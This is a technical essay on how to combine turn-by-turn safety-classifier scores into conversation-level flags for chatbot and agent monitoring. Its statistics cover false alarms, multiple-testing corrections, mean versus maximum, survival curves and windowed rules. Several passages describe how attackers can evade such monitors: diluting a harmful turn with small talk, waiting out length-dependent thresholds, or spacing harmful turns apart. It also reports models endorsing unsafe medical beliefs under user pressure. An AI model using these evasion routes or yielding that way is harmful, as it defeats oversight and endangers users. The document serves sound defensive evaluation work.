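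Not all papers use the term "false-positive rate" in the same way. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examines monitors for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It finds that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the monitors' alarms concern safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate. These percentages correspond to a precision of 42.1% to 60.6%. They don't measure the share of safe runs that the monitors flag.

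### When errors come in clusters

The 41% figure assumes that errors at different turns are independent, which is doubtful. A patient who says she is "drowning in work" may well use the same metaphor again. MindGuard also scores each message in the context of the whole conversation before it, so one misleading passage can affect several later scores.

If the average per-turn rate stays at 3.1% but all the errors fall in a fraction of the safe conversations, the rest never cause a false alarm.

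| Share of safe conversations prone to errors | Per-turn rate in those conversations | Share of all safe 17-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% | 41% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 33% |
| 25% | 12.4% | 22% |
| 10% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier makes the same number of mistakes in every row, about one for every two conversations. When only a tenth of the conversations are prone to errors, those conversations average more than five mistakes each, but the maximum counts each conversation only once, however many mistakes it contains. Precision in the example with 1% unsafe conversations therefore rises from 2% to about 8%.

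The pattern holds more generally. Let each conversation have its own error rate $A$, with average $a$, and let the errors within it be independent given that rate. Then

$$E\bigl[1-(1-A)^n\bigr] \le 1-(1-a)^n$$

because the curve $1-(1-A)^n$ flattens as $A$ increases, so the conversations with high rates add less than the conversations with low rates take away. Without any assumption about dependence, a rate of 3.1% at every one of 17 turns is compatible with anything from 3.1% to 52.7% of conversations. The upper end requires that no conversation ever contain two false alarms, which seems unlikely for real classifiers.

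Correlation that fades within a few turns has a much weaker effect. Suppose the noise in neighbouring scores has a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further turn. In a Gaussian model with the same 3.1% rate, the maximum still flags roughly 35% of safe conversations. The large reductions come from differences between conversations that last throughout, such as topic.

There is little direct evidence on how strongly false alarms cluster. Schessl measured correlations between neighbouring turns of 0.06 to 0.93 for different text measures. The highest were for running totals, which repeat earlier values by construction. He predicts, but did not measure, correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for turn-by-turn safety classifiers such as Llama Guard. Measuring the correlation between their scores would not be enough, because the formula uses the correlation between errors on safe turns, and scores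 can also rise together when a conversation really is becoming more dangerous.

*Peak + Accumulation* reports 121 false alarms, all from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All of them contain phrases that match the detector's list of suspicious patterns. Common themes include role-play, creative writing with authority figures, and discussions of what AI systems can do. People who enjoy such conversations are likely to have them again.

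Clustering therefore lowers the number of flagged conversations but spreads them less evenly across users. If the error-prone tenth of conversations come from the same users every week, those users trigger a false alarm almost every time, while most others never do. In a mental-health service, they might be the patients who talk most openly about past trauma. Farinhas and colleagues warn that needless escalation can damage the therapeutic relationship and make people less willing to disclose such things. However, clustered errors are easier to fix, because a developer who sees that many of them involve Dungeons & Dragons knows where to start.

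### Bonferroni and Šidák corrections

An operator can decide what share of safe conversations it is willing to flag and work backwards to a per-turn rate. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests and want to limit the chance of even one false positive. If the limit for the whole conversation is $\alpha$, the Šidák correction solves the false-alarm formula for $a$:

$$a = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

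The Bonferroni correction simply divides the allowance equally among the turns:

$$a = \frac{\alpha}{n}$$

To limit the false-alarm rate for a 17-turn conversation to 5%, Šidák allows a per-turn rate of 0.301% and Bonferroni allows 0.294%. The two methods rest on different assumptions. With Šidák, the conversation's false-alarm rate is exactly 5% if errors are independent, and lower if conversations differ in their error rates as in the table above.

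Bonferroni needs no assumption about how the tests depend on each other. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this in its proof for a detector that checks an image generator at each step. As with the upper limit for unsafe turns, the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the chances at each turn, which here is $n \times \alpha/n = \alpha$. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which checks a model's answer claim by claim as the model writes it, also uses Bonferroni but treats the tests as independent, so the chance of no false alarm is $(1-\alpha/n)^n$. With 17 turns this is 95.1%, slightly better than the 95% the operator asked for.

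Both corrections lower recall. For a rough estimate, suppose that the values behind the scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for safe and unsafe turns, and that the threshold with 3.1% false positives catches 90% of unsafe turns. (These assumptions imply an AUROC of 0.987, close to the 0.982 measured for MindGuard 8B.) Lowering the per-turn false positive rate to 0.294% then reduces recall per turn from 90% to about 65%. The right threshold is also hard to find with so little data, because a rate of 0.3% amounts to only about three false alarms in a test set with 1,092 safe turns.

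If errors cluster, the corrections are stricter than necessary. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows the drawback in a different setting, where a language model answers a question only if its estimated risk of error is low enough. With Bonferroni applied across five groups, the model answered 47.8% of the questions on one benchmark, compared with 58.4% without it. Both versions stayed within the error limit in all 500 trials, though only the corrected version comes with a proof that it will stay within the limit.

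### Setting the threshold on whole conversations

The threshold can be set using the highest score in each conversation, without assuming that scores are independent across turns. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) does this for AI agents, using a second model to score each step of a run. Applied to conversations, the procedure is to take a sample of safe ones, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only a share $\alpha$ of these maxima exceed it, with a margin for sampling error. The maxima already reflect the correlations and lengths in the sample, so the turns don't have to be independent or fixed in number, but new conversations do have to resemble those in the sample.

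To guarantee with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, an evaluation needs at least 59 whole safe conversations. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that none of them belongs to the highest-scoring 5% of safe conversations. The mental-health test set has only 50 safe conversations, which is too few even though they contain hundreds of turns.

Results from Sadhuka and colleagues show why a correction is necessary and how it can reduce the number of failures caught. They wanted to flag agent runs that would end in a wrong answer while flagging no more than 40% of the successful ones. On one question-answering dataset, the uncorrected step scores flagged 60% of successful runs and 84% of failed ones. With a threshold set on whole runs, the same scores flagged only 12% of successful runs but also only 36% of failed ones. A statistic that uses the whole sequence of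 scores flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones. Combining the scores differently therefore recovered much of the lost recall, without any adjustment to the uncorrected threshold.

### Should the threshold depend on length?

A threshold set on a mixture of short and long conversations controls the average false-positive rate, but the long ones still cause more than their share of false alarms. To give every length the same rate, the operator has to make the threshold stricter as conversations get longer. A message that would be flagged in a short conversation may then be missed in a long one. In the normal model above, with a Bonferroni limit of 5%, the rule catches a typical unsafe message 79% of the time in a five-turn conversation, 65% in a 17-turn conversation and 44% in a 100-turn conversation.

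Raising the threshold for longer conversations partly undoes the main advantage of using the maximum score, which is that small talk can't lower it. An attacker who knows about the rule can hide a harmful turn by chatting until the threshold exceeds that turn's score. A conversation flagged at turn 5 may also no longer be flagged at turn 50.

In a live conversation, the final length is unknown, so the threshold has to depend on the turns so far. If turn $t$ is allowed a false-alarm rate of $\alpha/t$, by analogy with Bonferroni, the allowances add up to more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, they total 17% over 17 turns. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) tried this rule on repeated statistical tests of a physical model and measured a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, against a target of 5%.

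Setting the false-alarm rate at turn $t$ to $\alpha/(t(t+1))$ keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below $\alpha$ for a conversation of any length, because the per-turn rates never add up to more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, however, the rate falls from 2.5% at turn 1 to 0.016% at turn 17. In the normal model, the rule would catch the same unsafe message 88% of the time at turn 1 and 33% of the time at turn 17.

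Whether flags in longer conversations should require stronger evidence depends on how the risk of harm grows with length. If every message has the same chance of being harmful, a flagged message at turn 50 is as likely to be a real case as one at turn 5, so there is no reason to require more evidence for it. Long conversations then cause more false alarms, but they also contain more harm. If each conversation has the same chance of containing one harmful message, regardless of length, a message in a hundred-turn conversation is one-twentieth as likely to be harmful as a message in a five-turn conversation, and stronger evidence would be appropriate. An operator can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by comparing the share of unsafe conversations at different lengths in labelled traffic.

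A system can also reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold, for example by requiring two flagged turns before it flags a conversation or by checking flagged turns a second time.

### Unsafe conversations flagged for the wrong turn

False alarms can also make recall look better. An unsafe conversation usually contains safe turns, and if the classifier wrongly flags one of them, taking the maximum score flags the whole conversation even if the classifier missed the harmful turn.

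If a classifier wrongly flags 3.1% of safe turns, and these errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a conversation with 16 safe turns and one unsafe turn. When any flagged turn counts as catching the conversation, these false alarms inflate the catch rate. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe turns appears to catch 94% of such conversations, one that catches half appears to catch 70%, and one that catches none appears to catch 40%. The inflation is largest for the weakest classifiers and grows with the number of turns.

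Conversation-level metrics usually include these lucky catches. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guard for AI agents, counts an unsafe run as caught if the guard intervenes at any step before the run ends. It also reports the share of safe runs with an intervention, so readers can spot a guard that intervenes indiscriminately. Comparing the two rates is fair only if the safe and unsafe runs are about equally long.

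It can be hard to tell whether an early flag is a real detection or a false alarm in a conversation that later turns harmful. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests classifiers on 500 template-based, five-turn conversations that build up to a harmful request in the last turn. One classifier flagged all 500, and in the median conversation it did so by turn 2. The paper concludes that the language of the build-up is detectable. That may be true, but a classifier that flagged any question phrased in the same way, harmful or not, would have achieved the same result. Running the classifier on harmless conversations with the same openings would help distinguish the two explanations.

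The effect of flagging the wrong turn depends on what happens after the flag. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may still find the harmful message if the user has already sent it. A system that blocks only the flagged turn would stop a harmless message and let the harmful one through. For such a system, recall should count a conversation as caught only if at least one of its unsafe turns reaches the threshold.

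## What the mean measures and when it is the better choice

The maximum depends on a single score, whereas the mean uses every score in the conversation:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

The mean measures how unsafe a conversation was on average, not whether it contained anything unsafe. If the scores are calibrated, the mean is the expected share of unsafe turns. It can't exceed the highest score, so at the same threshold it never flags a conversation that the maximum clears. Operators therefore need a lower threshold for the mean than for the maximum.

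### Dilution

Suppose one turn scores $s$ and the other $n-1$ turns score $b$. The mean is then

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s + (n-1)b}{n} = b + \frac{s-b}{n}$$

The harmful turn raises the mean above the background score $b$ by $(s-b)/n$, so its effect halves whenever the conversation doubles in length. The mean falls below a threshold $\tau$ once $n$ exceeds $(s-b)/(\tau-b)$. With conversation A's scores of 0.90 and 0.05, very few safe turns are enough to bring the mean below the threshold.

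| Threshold on the mean | Safe turns that bring A below it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

An attacker can produce that much small talk in minutes and doesn't need to disguise the harmful turn. A better classifier would hardly help, because even if it gave A's harmful turn a perfect 1.00, the mean over ten turns would rise only from 0.135 to 0.145. A threshold of 0.06 would still flag the chat after 84 safe turns, but it would also flag any chat whose turns average slightly more than the 0.05 of ordinary small talk.

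A recency-weighted mean gives recent turns more weight. With a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, each turn counts $\lambda$ times as much as the one after it:

$$\bar{s}_\lambda = \frac{\sum_t \lambda^{\,n-t} s_t}{\sum_t \lambda^{\,n-t}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, conversation A scores 0.24 if the harmful turn comes last and 0.08 if it comes first. The newest turn always keeps at least a fifth of the total weight, so an attacker can't dilute a harmful turn in advance with a long run of safe ones. Adding safe turns afterwards works better, because six of them cut the harmful turn's weight to about a quarter. This rule suits a decision about the present, such as whether to switch to a more cautious model now, but it is a poor basis for judging the whole conversation.

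### What averaging gains

Suppose each score is the turn's true value plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances add, so the noise in the sum of $n$ scores has variance $n\sigma^2$, and the noise in their mean has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.20, the noise in the mean of 16 turns has a standard deviation of 0.05. As a conversation gets longer, the noise averages out in the mean, whereas it tends to push the highest score up.

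Errors that recur throughout a conversation limit this benefit. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the mean is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.20$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the standard error of the mean never falls below 0.11, however long the conversation. The mean of a hundred turns is then only slightly more precise than the mean of three independent ones.

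A simple model shows how much the choice of aggregation rule can matter. Each conversation has ten turns, and the value behind each turn's score has independent, normally distributed noise. In one kind of unsafe conversation, this value is raised by one standard deviation on every turn, and in the other it is raised by three standard deviations on a single turn. The calculated AUROCs for distinguishing each kind from safe conversations are as follows.

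| Unsafe conversations | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All ten turns raised by 1 standard deviation | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| One turn raised by 3 standard deviations | 0.75 | 0.92 |

### One unsafe turn or a whole unsafe conversation

We can derive the best aggregation rule from how the harm is spread across turns. The likelihood ratio $\ell_t$ is how many times more probable the score of turn $t$ is if the turn is unsafe than if it is safe. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the conversations with the highest likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall at a given false-positive rate. We therefore need to combine the per-turn ratios into one for the whole conversation.

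Suppose first that all turns share one hidden state, such as whether the user is pursuing a harmful project. If the scores are independent once that state is fixed, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log L_{\text{all}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \ell_t$$

Among conversations of equal length, ranking by this sum is the same as ranking by the mean of the log-likelihood ratios.

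Now suppose that an unsafe conversation has exactly one unsafe turn, which could equally well be any of them. If it is turn $t$, the other turns are as probable as in a safe conversation and cancel out, leaving $\ell_t$. Averaging over the $n$ possible positions gives

$$L_{\text{one}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t$$

This is also an average, but the ratios it averages have no upper limit, so one very large ratio dominates it. Ranking by the maximum then gives nearly the same order as ranking by this average.

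To apply either formula, one has to convert scores into likelihood ratios. A calibrated score $s$ corresponds to odds of $s/(1-s)$, and by Bayes' rule these are the likelihood ratio times the odds before seeing the turn. With $\pi$ as the base rate of unsafe turns in the data on which the classifier is calibrated,

$$\ell = \frac{s/(1-s)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If one turn in ten is unsafe, the prior odds that a turn is unsafe are 1 to 9. A score of 0.90 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 81, 0.40 to 6, and 0.05 to 0.47, which is weak evidence that the turn is safe.

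| | Truth | All turns share one state | Exactly one turn is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| B | unsafe | 60 million | 6.0 |
| C | safe | 0.0006 | 0.47 |
| D | safe | 0.06 | 5.5 |

If harm always ran through a whole conversation, A's scores would be about ten times as likely in a safe conversation as in a harmful one, because a harmful one would rarely have nine calm turns. If harm came in single turns, A would be the most suspicious of the four conversations, and its one high score would supply 95% of the sum. B's ratios of 6 multiply to 60 million if harm runs throughout and average 6 if it comes in single turns.

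The first column ranks the conversations in the same order as their mean scores. The second column gives nearly the same order as the maximum but puts B above D. B's lead is small and would vanish if the misread line in D had scored 0.87 instead of 0.85.

Evidence for a single unsafe turn also weakens as a conversation grows, because a longer conversation has more turns where a stray high score could occur. Ninety more safe turns would reduce A's ratio in the second column from 8.5 to 1.3. But a high enough score remains strong evidence even in a long conversation. If the harmful turn had scored 0.999, the ratio would be about 90 after a hundred turns, while the mean would be 0.06.

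The ordinary mean is only a substitute for the mean of log-likelihood ratios, and the two differ most when scores are extreme. Raising A's harmful turn from 0.90 to 0.999 barely changes the mean score, but it moves the odds in the first column from 10:1 in favour of safety to 11:1 in favour of harm. Averaging the logarithms is better if such scores are reliable enough to justify that change. A guard like Na's gives almost all turns a score of zero or one, so the log ratios would be infinite, and one mistaken zero could cause a harmful conversation to be judged safe. With the ordinary mean, any one score can change the result by at most $1/n$.

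Both formulas assume that the scores are independent given the truth. If B's ten scores all reflect the same doubt, the ratio is 6, not 60 million. If the noise is normally distributed and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the log ratio has to be divided by $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. B's ratio is then 26, so if one in ten conversations is unsafe, B is 74% likely to be unsafe. This correction is the same for every ten-turn conversation, so it doesn't change their ranking, but a threshold chosen by assuming independence would be wrong.

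An operator must also know how often each score occurs in harmful and harmless conversations. Calibration on single turns doesn't show this, so the operator has to count it in labelled data. If a score of 0.40 is equally common in both, its likelihood ratio is 1, and ten turns with that score are no more informative than one.

### Averages and judgments of whole conversations

The mean should be the better choice for harms that build up over a conversation, and an audit of mental-health chats provides some evidence for this. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with conditions such as depression or mania. Each simulated user sought something potentially harmful from a chatbot, such as approval of a risky plan or agreement with a delusion. They ran each of 30 user profiles three times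 with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations. The conversations had a median of eight turns and a total of 6,329, counting a user message and its reply as one turn.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the chatbot's behavior in each turn from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), without seeing the rest of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each complete conversation on the same scale. Ranking the 810 conversations by average turn score gave a similar order to ranking them by whole-conversation score, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

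The correlation doesn't show that the mean is better than the maximum, which might track the whole-conversation score equally well. Part of the correlation comes from large differences between the chatbots, since any reasonable rule would separate a consistently safe model from a consistently harmful one. The two judges come from the same company and used the same rubric, so they may share biases. Dilution was also unlikely to affect the mean much, because the chats ended after ten turns at most, or sooner if the model simulating the user judged that the chatbot had failed.

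Human raters were less consistent than the two judges. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate 375 of the turns. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with each other's at only 0.41. Averaging is attractive when turn ratings are this noisy, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

The study also casts doubt on the independence assumption. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower on average. An unsafe reply therefore makes later ones worse, rather than only revealing an existing state.

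The mean doesn't depend on the order of the turns, so it also can't distinguish a chatbot that recovers from one that deteriorates. Weilnhammer and colleagues found both patterns. Four turns rated 8, 8, 1 and 1 have the same average as four rated 1, 1, 8 and 8, although the second conversation probably leaves the user in more danger.

### Average safety and the first failure

Researchers testing a chatbot can report how safe its replies were on average or how long it lasted before its first unsafe reply. The second measure adds timing to the any-turn label. Researchers usually show it as a survival curve, which gives the share of conversations without a failure up to each turn.

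Conversations of different lengths complicate this. One that ends safely at turn 3 might have failed at turn 4, so its time to failure is "censored": it is known only to be longer than three turns. The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles this by counting only the conversations still running. If $n_i$ conversations reach turn $i$ without a failure and $d_i$ of them fail there, the estimated survival up to turn $t$ is

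$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, another 30 end safely after that turn, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail at turn 2. Estimated survival is $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%. Counting 16 failures among 100 conversations would give 84%, because it treats the 30 short conversations as if they had passed a second turn. The estimator assumes that conversations that end early would have been as likely to fail later as those that continue. This is doubtful in real use, where persistent attackers may stay longer than ordinary users.

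Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *SaFeR-Steer*. They train models that accept images and text to withstand multi-turn attacks, and test them on 3,227 dialogues of one to ten turns, each a user message with its reply. A judge model scores the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, where higher is safer. A dialogue passes on safety if its replies average at least 2.8, and the threshold for average helpfulness is 2.5 out of 3. The caption of the results table instead describes averages over only those turns that meet both thresholds, which would be a different measure. In the survival analysis, a dialogue fails at the first reply that scores below 2.

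A dialogue with nine replies scored 3 and one scored 1 averages exactly 2.8, so it passes on average safety but counts as a failure in the survival analysis. A dialogue with ten replies scored 2 never triggers a failure, but its average of 2.0 is far too low to pass.

The content of the failing reply also matters. On this scale, a 1 is a curt refusal with no explanation or alternative, and only negative scores indicate harmful content. A mildly harmful reply scores −1, four points below the top, so a dialogue containing one would need at least 20 turns to average 2.8, even if every other reply were perfect. The dialogues have at most ten turns, so none that contains a harmful reply can pass the average rule. The looser threshold of 2.6, which Hu, Li and colleagues also tried, would pass a dialogue with nine perfect replies and one mildly harmful one. An average can thus be a strict test if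 the threshold is close to the maximum and the dialogues are short.

| Model | Average safety passes | No unsafe reply | Last reply doesn't fail | Estimated survival through turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 13% | 18% | 44% | 6% |
| 3B, after training | 56% | 68% | 97% | 68% |
| 7B, before training | 25% | 32% | 56% | 13% |
| 7B, after training | 65% | 72% | 97% | 71% |

The trained models do better on every measure, but the size of the remaining problem depends greatly on which measure is used. The trained 7B model's last reply is unsafe in 3% of dialogues, while 28% of dialogues contain at least one unsafe reply.

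The researchers also combine the two approaches when selecting training dialogues, requiring the lowest safety score in a dialogue to reach one threshold and the average helpfulness score to reach another. Averaging suits helpfulness because a helpful reply can make up for an earlier unhelpful one. *SafeDialBench* (2025) likewise uses the lowest turn score as the dialogue's safety score.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted dialogues in which a patient presses the model to agree with an unsafe medical belief over five turns, each a message with its reply. Across 48,000 conversations, 50.5% of replies endorsed the belief, but 86.8% of conversations contained at least one such reply.

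| Model | Unsafe replies | Conversations with an unsafe reply | Turns withstood before the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.9% | 78.3% | 2.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.9% | 71.2% | 2.64 |
| MedGemma-4B | 46.2% | 90.4% | 1.98 |
| MedGemma-27B | 47.6% | 87.9% | 2.16 |

GPT-OSS-120B has a better average than Llama-3.1-70B but fails in more conversations. The published figures imply that it gives about 2.2 unsafe replies per failed conversation, compared with 2.9 for the Llama model. Having fewer unsafe replies in each failed conversation lowers its average but doesn't protect more patients from unsafe advice. The smaller MedGemma model has a slightly better average than the larger one, but it fails in more conversations and fails sooner.

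The last column needs a rule for counting conversations that never fail. Joy and Farhan count each as five turns, the length of the test, so the true time to failure could be longer. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar measure, the area under the survival curve up to a fixed limit. A median needs no such rule, but only if at least half the conversations fail. In *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which measures when models' answers become inconsistent, the median is about four rounds for high-risk conversations and roughly eight for low-risk ones, and the test ended at eight.

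A plot of safety against turn number can show the share of replies that are safe at each turn, whereas a survival curve shows the share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a copy of each model play a persistent user making one of two harmful requests. Counting every message as a turn, they report the share of safe replies at each point. It fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at message 101, depending on the model and request. These shares include replies in conversations that had already failed, so a model can appear to recover. In *MedPRESS*, the share of replies that weren't unsafe rose from 41.5% at turn 2 to 61.0% at turn 3, but only 40.9% of conversations had got past turn 2 without a failure. Survival through a given turn can't exceed the share of safe replies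 at that turn, so at most 15–44% of the conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran to message 101 had no unsafe replies.

Anyone who publishes a failure rate should therefore state which of these measures it is. The unit matters in ordinary traffic too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health dialogues, argues for reporting the violation rate together with the time to the first violation. To compare either figure across studies, readers also need to know the threshold, the maximum conversation length and how the researchers treated conversations that ended early.

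## Rules between the maximum and the mean

Of conversations A and B, the maximum catches only A at a threshold of 0.5, and the mean catches only B at 0.3. Several rules lie between the two. Each has a parameter that sets how much the highest scores count, and at one end of the parameter's range the rule becomes the maximum. The table shows the results of applying each rule, at one setting, to the four conversations. A and D each have their single high score at turn 5.

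| Rule | A (unsafe) | B (unsafe) | C (safe) | D (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Log-mean-exp, $b = 10$ | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the top 2 scores | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Highest moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Highest mean over 3 turns | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.135 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Second-highest score | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

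B and C each consist of ten equal scores, so every rule returns that score. The rules differ in how they rank a conversation with a single spike relative to B's steady 0.40. None of them separates A from D by more than 0.05, the difference between their highest classifier scores. The three-turn window classifies all four conversations correctly at a threshold of 0.33, but only by luck, as with the mean.

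### The highest k scores

Write the turn scores in descending order as $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$. The top-$k$ mean averages the first $k$ of them:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}$$

The top-$k$ mean equals the maximum when $k = 1$ and the mean when $k = n$. For conversation A, it is 0.475 at $k = 2$ and 0.33 at $k = 3$. Once a conversation has at least $k$ turns, further turns can't lower the score, so an attacker can't dilute a harmful turn with small talk. The rule does reduce the effect of a lone harmful turn on the score, by a factor that depends on $k$, not conversation length.

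That protection requires a fixed $k$. If the operator averages the top fifth of the turns, $k$ grows with the conversation and safe turns can again dilute the score, although an attacker needs five times as many of them as with the ordinary mean. Percentiles have a similar weakness, since a 90th percentile of turn scores would miss a single high score in a conversation of twenty turns. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which looks for hidden escalation in chatbot conversations, combines token scores into dialogue scores using means, minimums, top-$k$ averages and percentiles to compare its method with other classifiers.

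The $k$-of-$n$ rule flags a conversation if at least $k$ of its $n$ turns reach the threshold. This is equivalent to comparing the $k$th-highest score with the threshold:

$$\text{at least } k \text{ turns have } s_t \ge \tau \iff s_{(k)} \ge \tau$$

In the top-2 mean, A's score of 0.90 makes up for its second score of 0.05. The 2-of-$n$ rule requires a second flag, so A scores only 0.05, the same as harmless small talk. Raising $k$ moves this rule through the median to the minimum, not toward the mean. At the minimum, a single safe turn is enough for the whole conversation to be scored as safe.

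### The price of a second flag

Requiring two flagged turns is an obvious way to reduce false alarms. Take again the safe conversation with 17 turns, a per-turn false-positive rate of 3.1% and independent errors, which one flag would condemn about 41% of the time. The chance of at least two false alarms is

$$1 - 0.969^{17} - 17 \times 0.031 \times 0.969^{16} \approx 0.10$$

Suppose that one of the 17 turns is unsafe and that the classifier catches 90% of unsafe turns. A rule that requires one flag detects 94% of such conversations. Requiring two flags reduces this to 36%, and each of those detections depends on a false alarm, since only one turn is unsafe.

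The operator could have reached the same 10% by keeping the maximum and raising the threshold. In the normal model used earlier, the higher threshold gives a per-turn false-positive rate of 0.59% and a per-turn recall of about 74%.

| Unsafe turns among the 17 | One flag | Two flags | One flag, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 94% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% | 94% |
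| 3 | >99% | 98% | 98% |

The stricter threshold does much better than the two-flag rule when a conversation has one unsafe turn and somewhat better when it has two. The two-flag rule does as well only when there are three. It suits an operator looking for repeated harm, but it is a poor way to detect whether any turn was unsafe. Of the *TAF-MED* conversations with at least one unsafe reply, 30% had exactly one, and a two-flag rule would miss all of those even with a perfect classifier. A live system would also have to wait for the second flag, and by then the user would already have the first harmful reply.

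Requiring a second flag is more useful when the classifier's mistakes come with extreme scores. A slightly stricter threshold would still flag the question about mosquitoes that scored 0.99, while a two-flag rule clears it unless the classifier makes the same mistake again, which is likely when errors cluster. In the next table, the average per-turn rate stays at 3.1% while the errors are concentrated in a shrinking share of safe conversations.

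| Share of safe conversations prone to errors | Flagged with one flag | Flagged with two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 25% | 22% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, requiring a second flag barely helps, because the error-prone conversations average more than five false alarms each. If the classifier misclassifies a line of a fantasy battle as real violence at turn 6, it will probably have done the same to another line by turn 12. In the middle rows, clustered errors make the two-flag rule worse than independent errors would, but they make the one-flag rule better. The operator can tell which row applies only by counting flags per conversation in safe traffic.

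### Windows and moving averages

The rules so far ignore where the high scores fall. A rolling mean averages $w$ consecutive turns, and the conversation gets the highest such average:

$$R_w = \max_{t \ge w}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} s_i$$

The rule is the maximum at $w = 1$ and the mean at $w = n$. Safe turns outside the window don't affect the score, so A scores 0.33 with a three-turn window whether the chat has ten turns or a thousand. When $w$ is between 1 and $n$, the score can fall below the mean. For example, three turns with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.6, but both two-turn windows average 0.45.

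Averaging over a window relies on unsafe turns being adjacent, in which case it reduces the noise and keeps the signal. If three neighbouring turns are each raised by two standard deviations, and their errors are independent, the mean of the three rises by 3.5 of its own standard deviations. A single turn raised by three standard deviations raises that mean by only 1.7. The highest window mean still drifts upward as a safe conversation gets longer, because there are about as many windows as turns, though from a lower level than the highest single-turn score.

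Once a turn has left the window, it has no influence on later averages. An exponential moving average forgets more gradually. It mixes each new score with the previous average,

$$E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0,$$

and the conversation gets the highest $E_t$. A turn's weight shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$ with every turn that follows. This is nearly the recency-weighted mean described earlier, with $\lambda = 1-\alpha$, except that the decision uses the highest value the average ever reached instead of its last value. Later small talk therefore can't undo an alarm.

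At $\alpha = 1$ the moving average is the maximum. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is as noisy as a three-turn mean in a long conversation, but it responds more strongly to a single bad turn because it gives the newest turn half the weight instead of a third. The starting value also matters. If A's harmful turn comes first, A scores 0.45 when the average starts at zero and 0.90 when it starts at the first score.

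To see what each rule forgets, put two harmful turns with scores of 0.90 into a long conversation whose other turns score 0.05.

| Position of the two harmful turns | Top 2 | Three-turn window | Moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Two safe turns between them | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Five safe turns between them | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

When two safe turns separate two harmful ones, the windowed score is no higher than it would be for one harmful turn. When five safe turns separate them, the first harmful turn has almost no effect on the moving average. An attacker can exploit this by spacing out harmful turns, and a user who returns to a dangerous subject every few turns produces the same pattern unintentionally. The top-2 mean avoids this problem because it ignores the distance between turns, but that also means it can't distinguish a sudden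 escalation from two unrelated false alarms forty turns apart.

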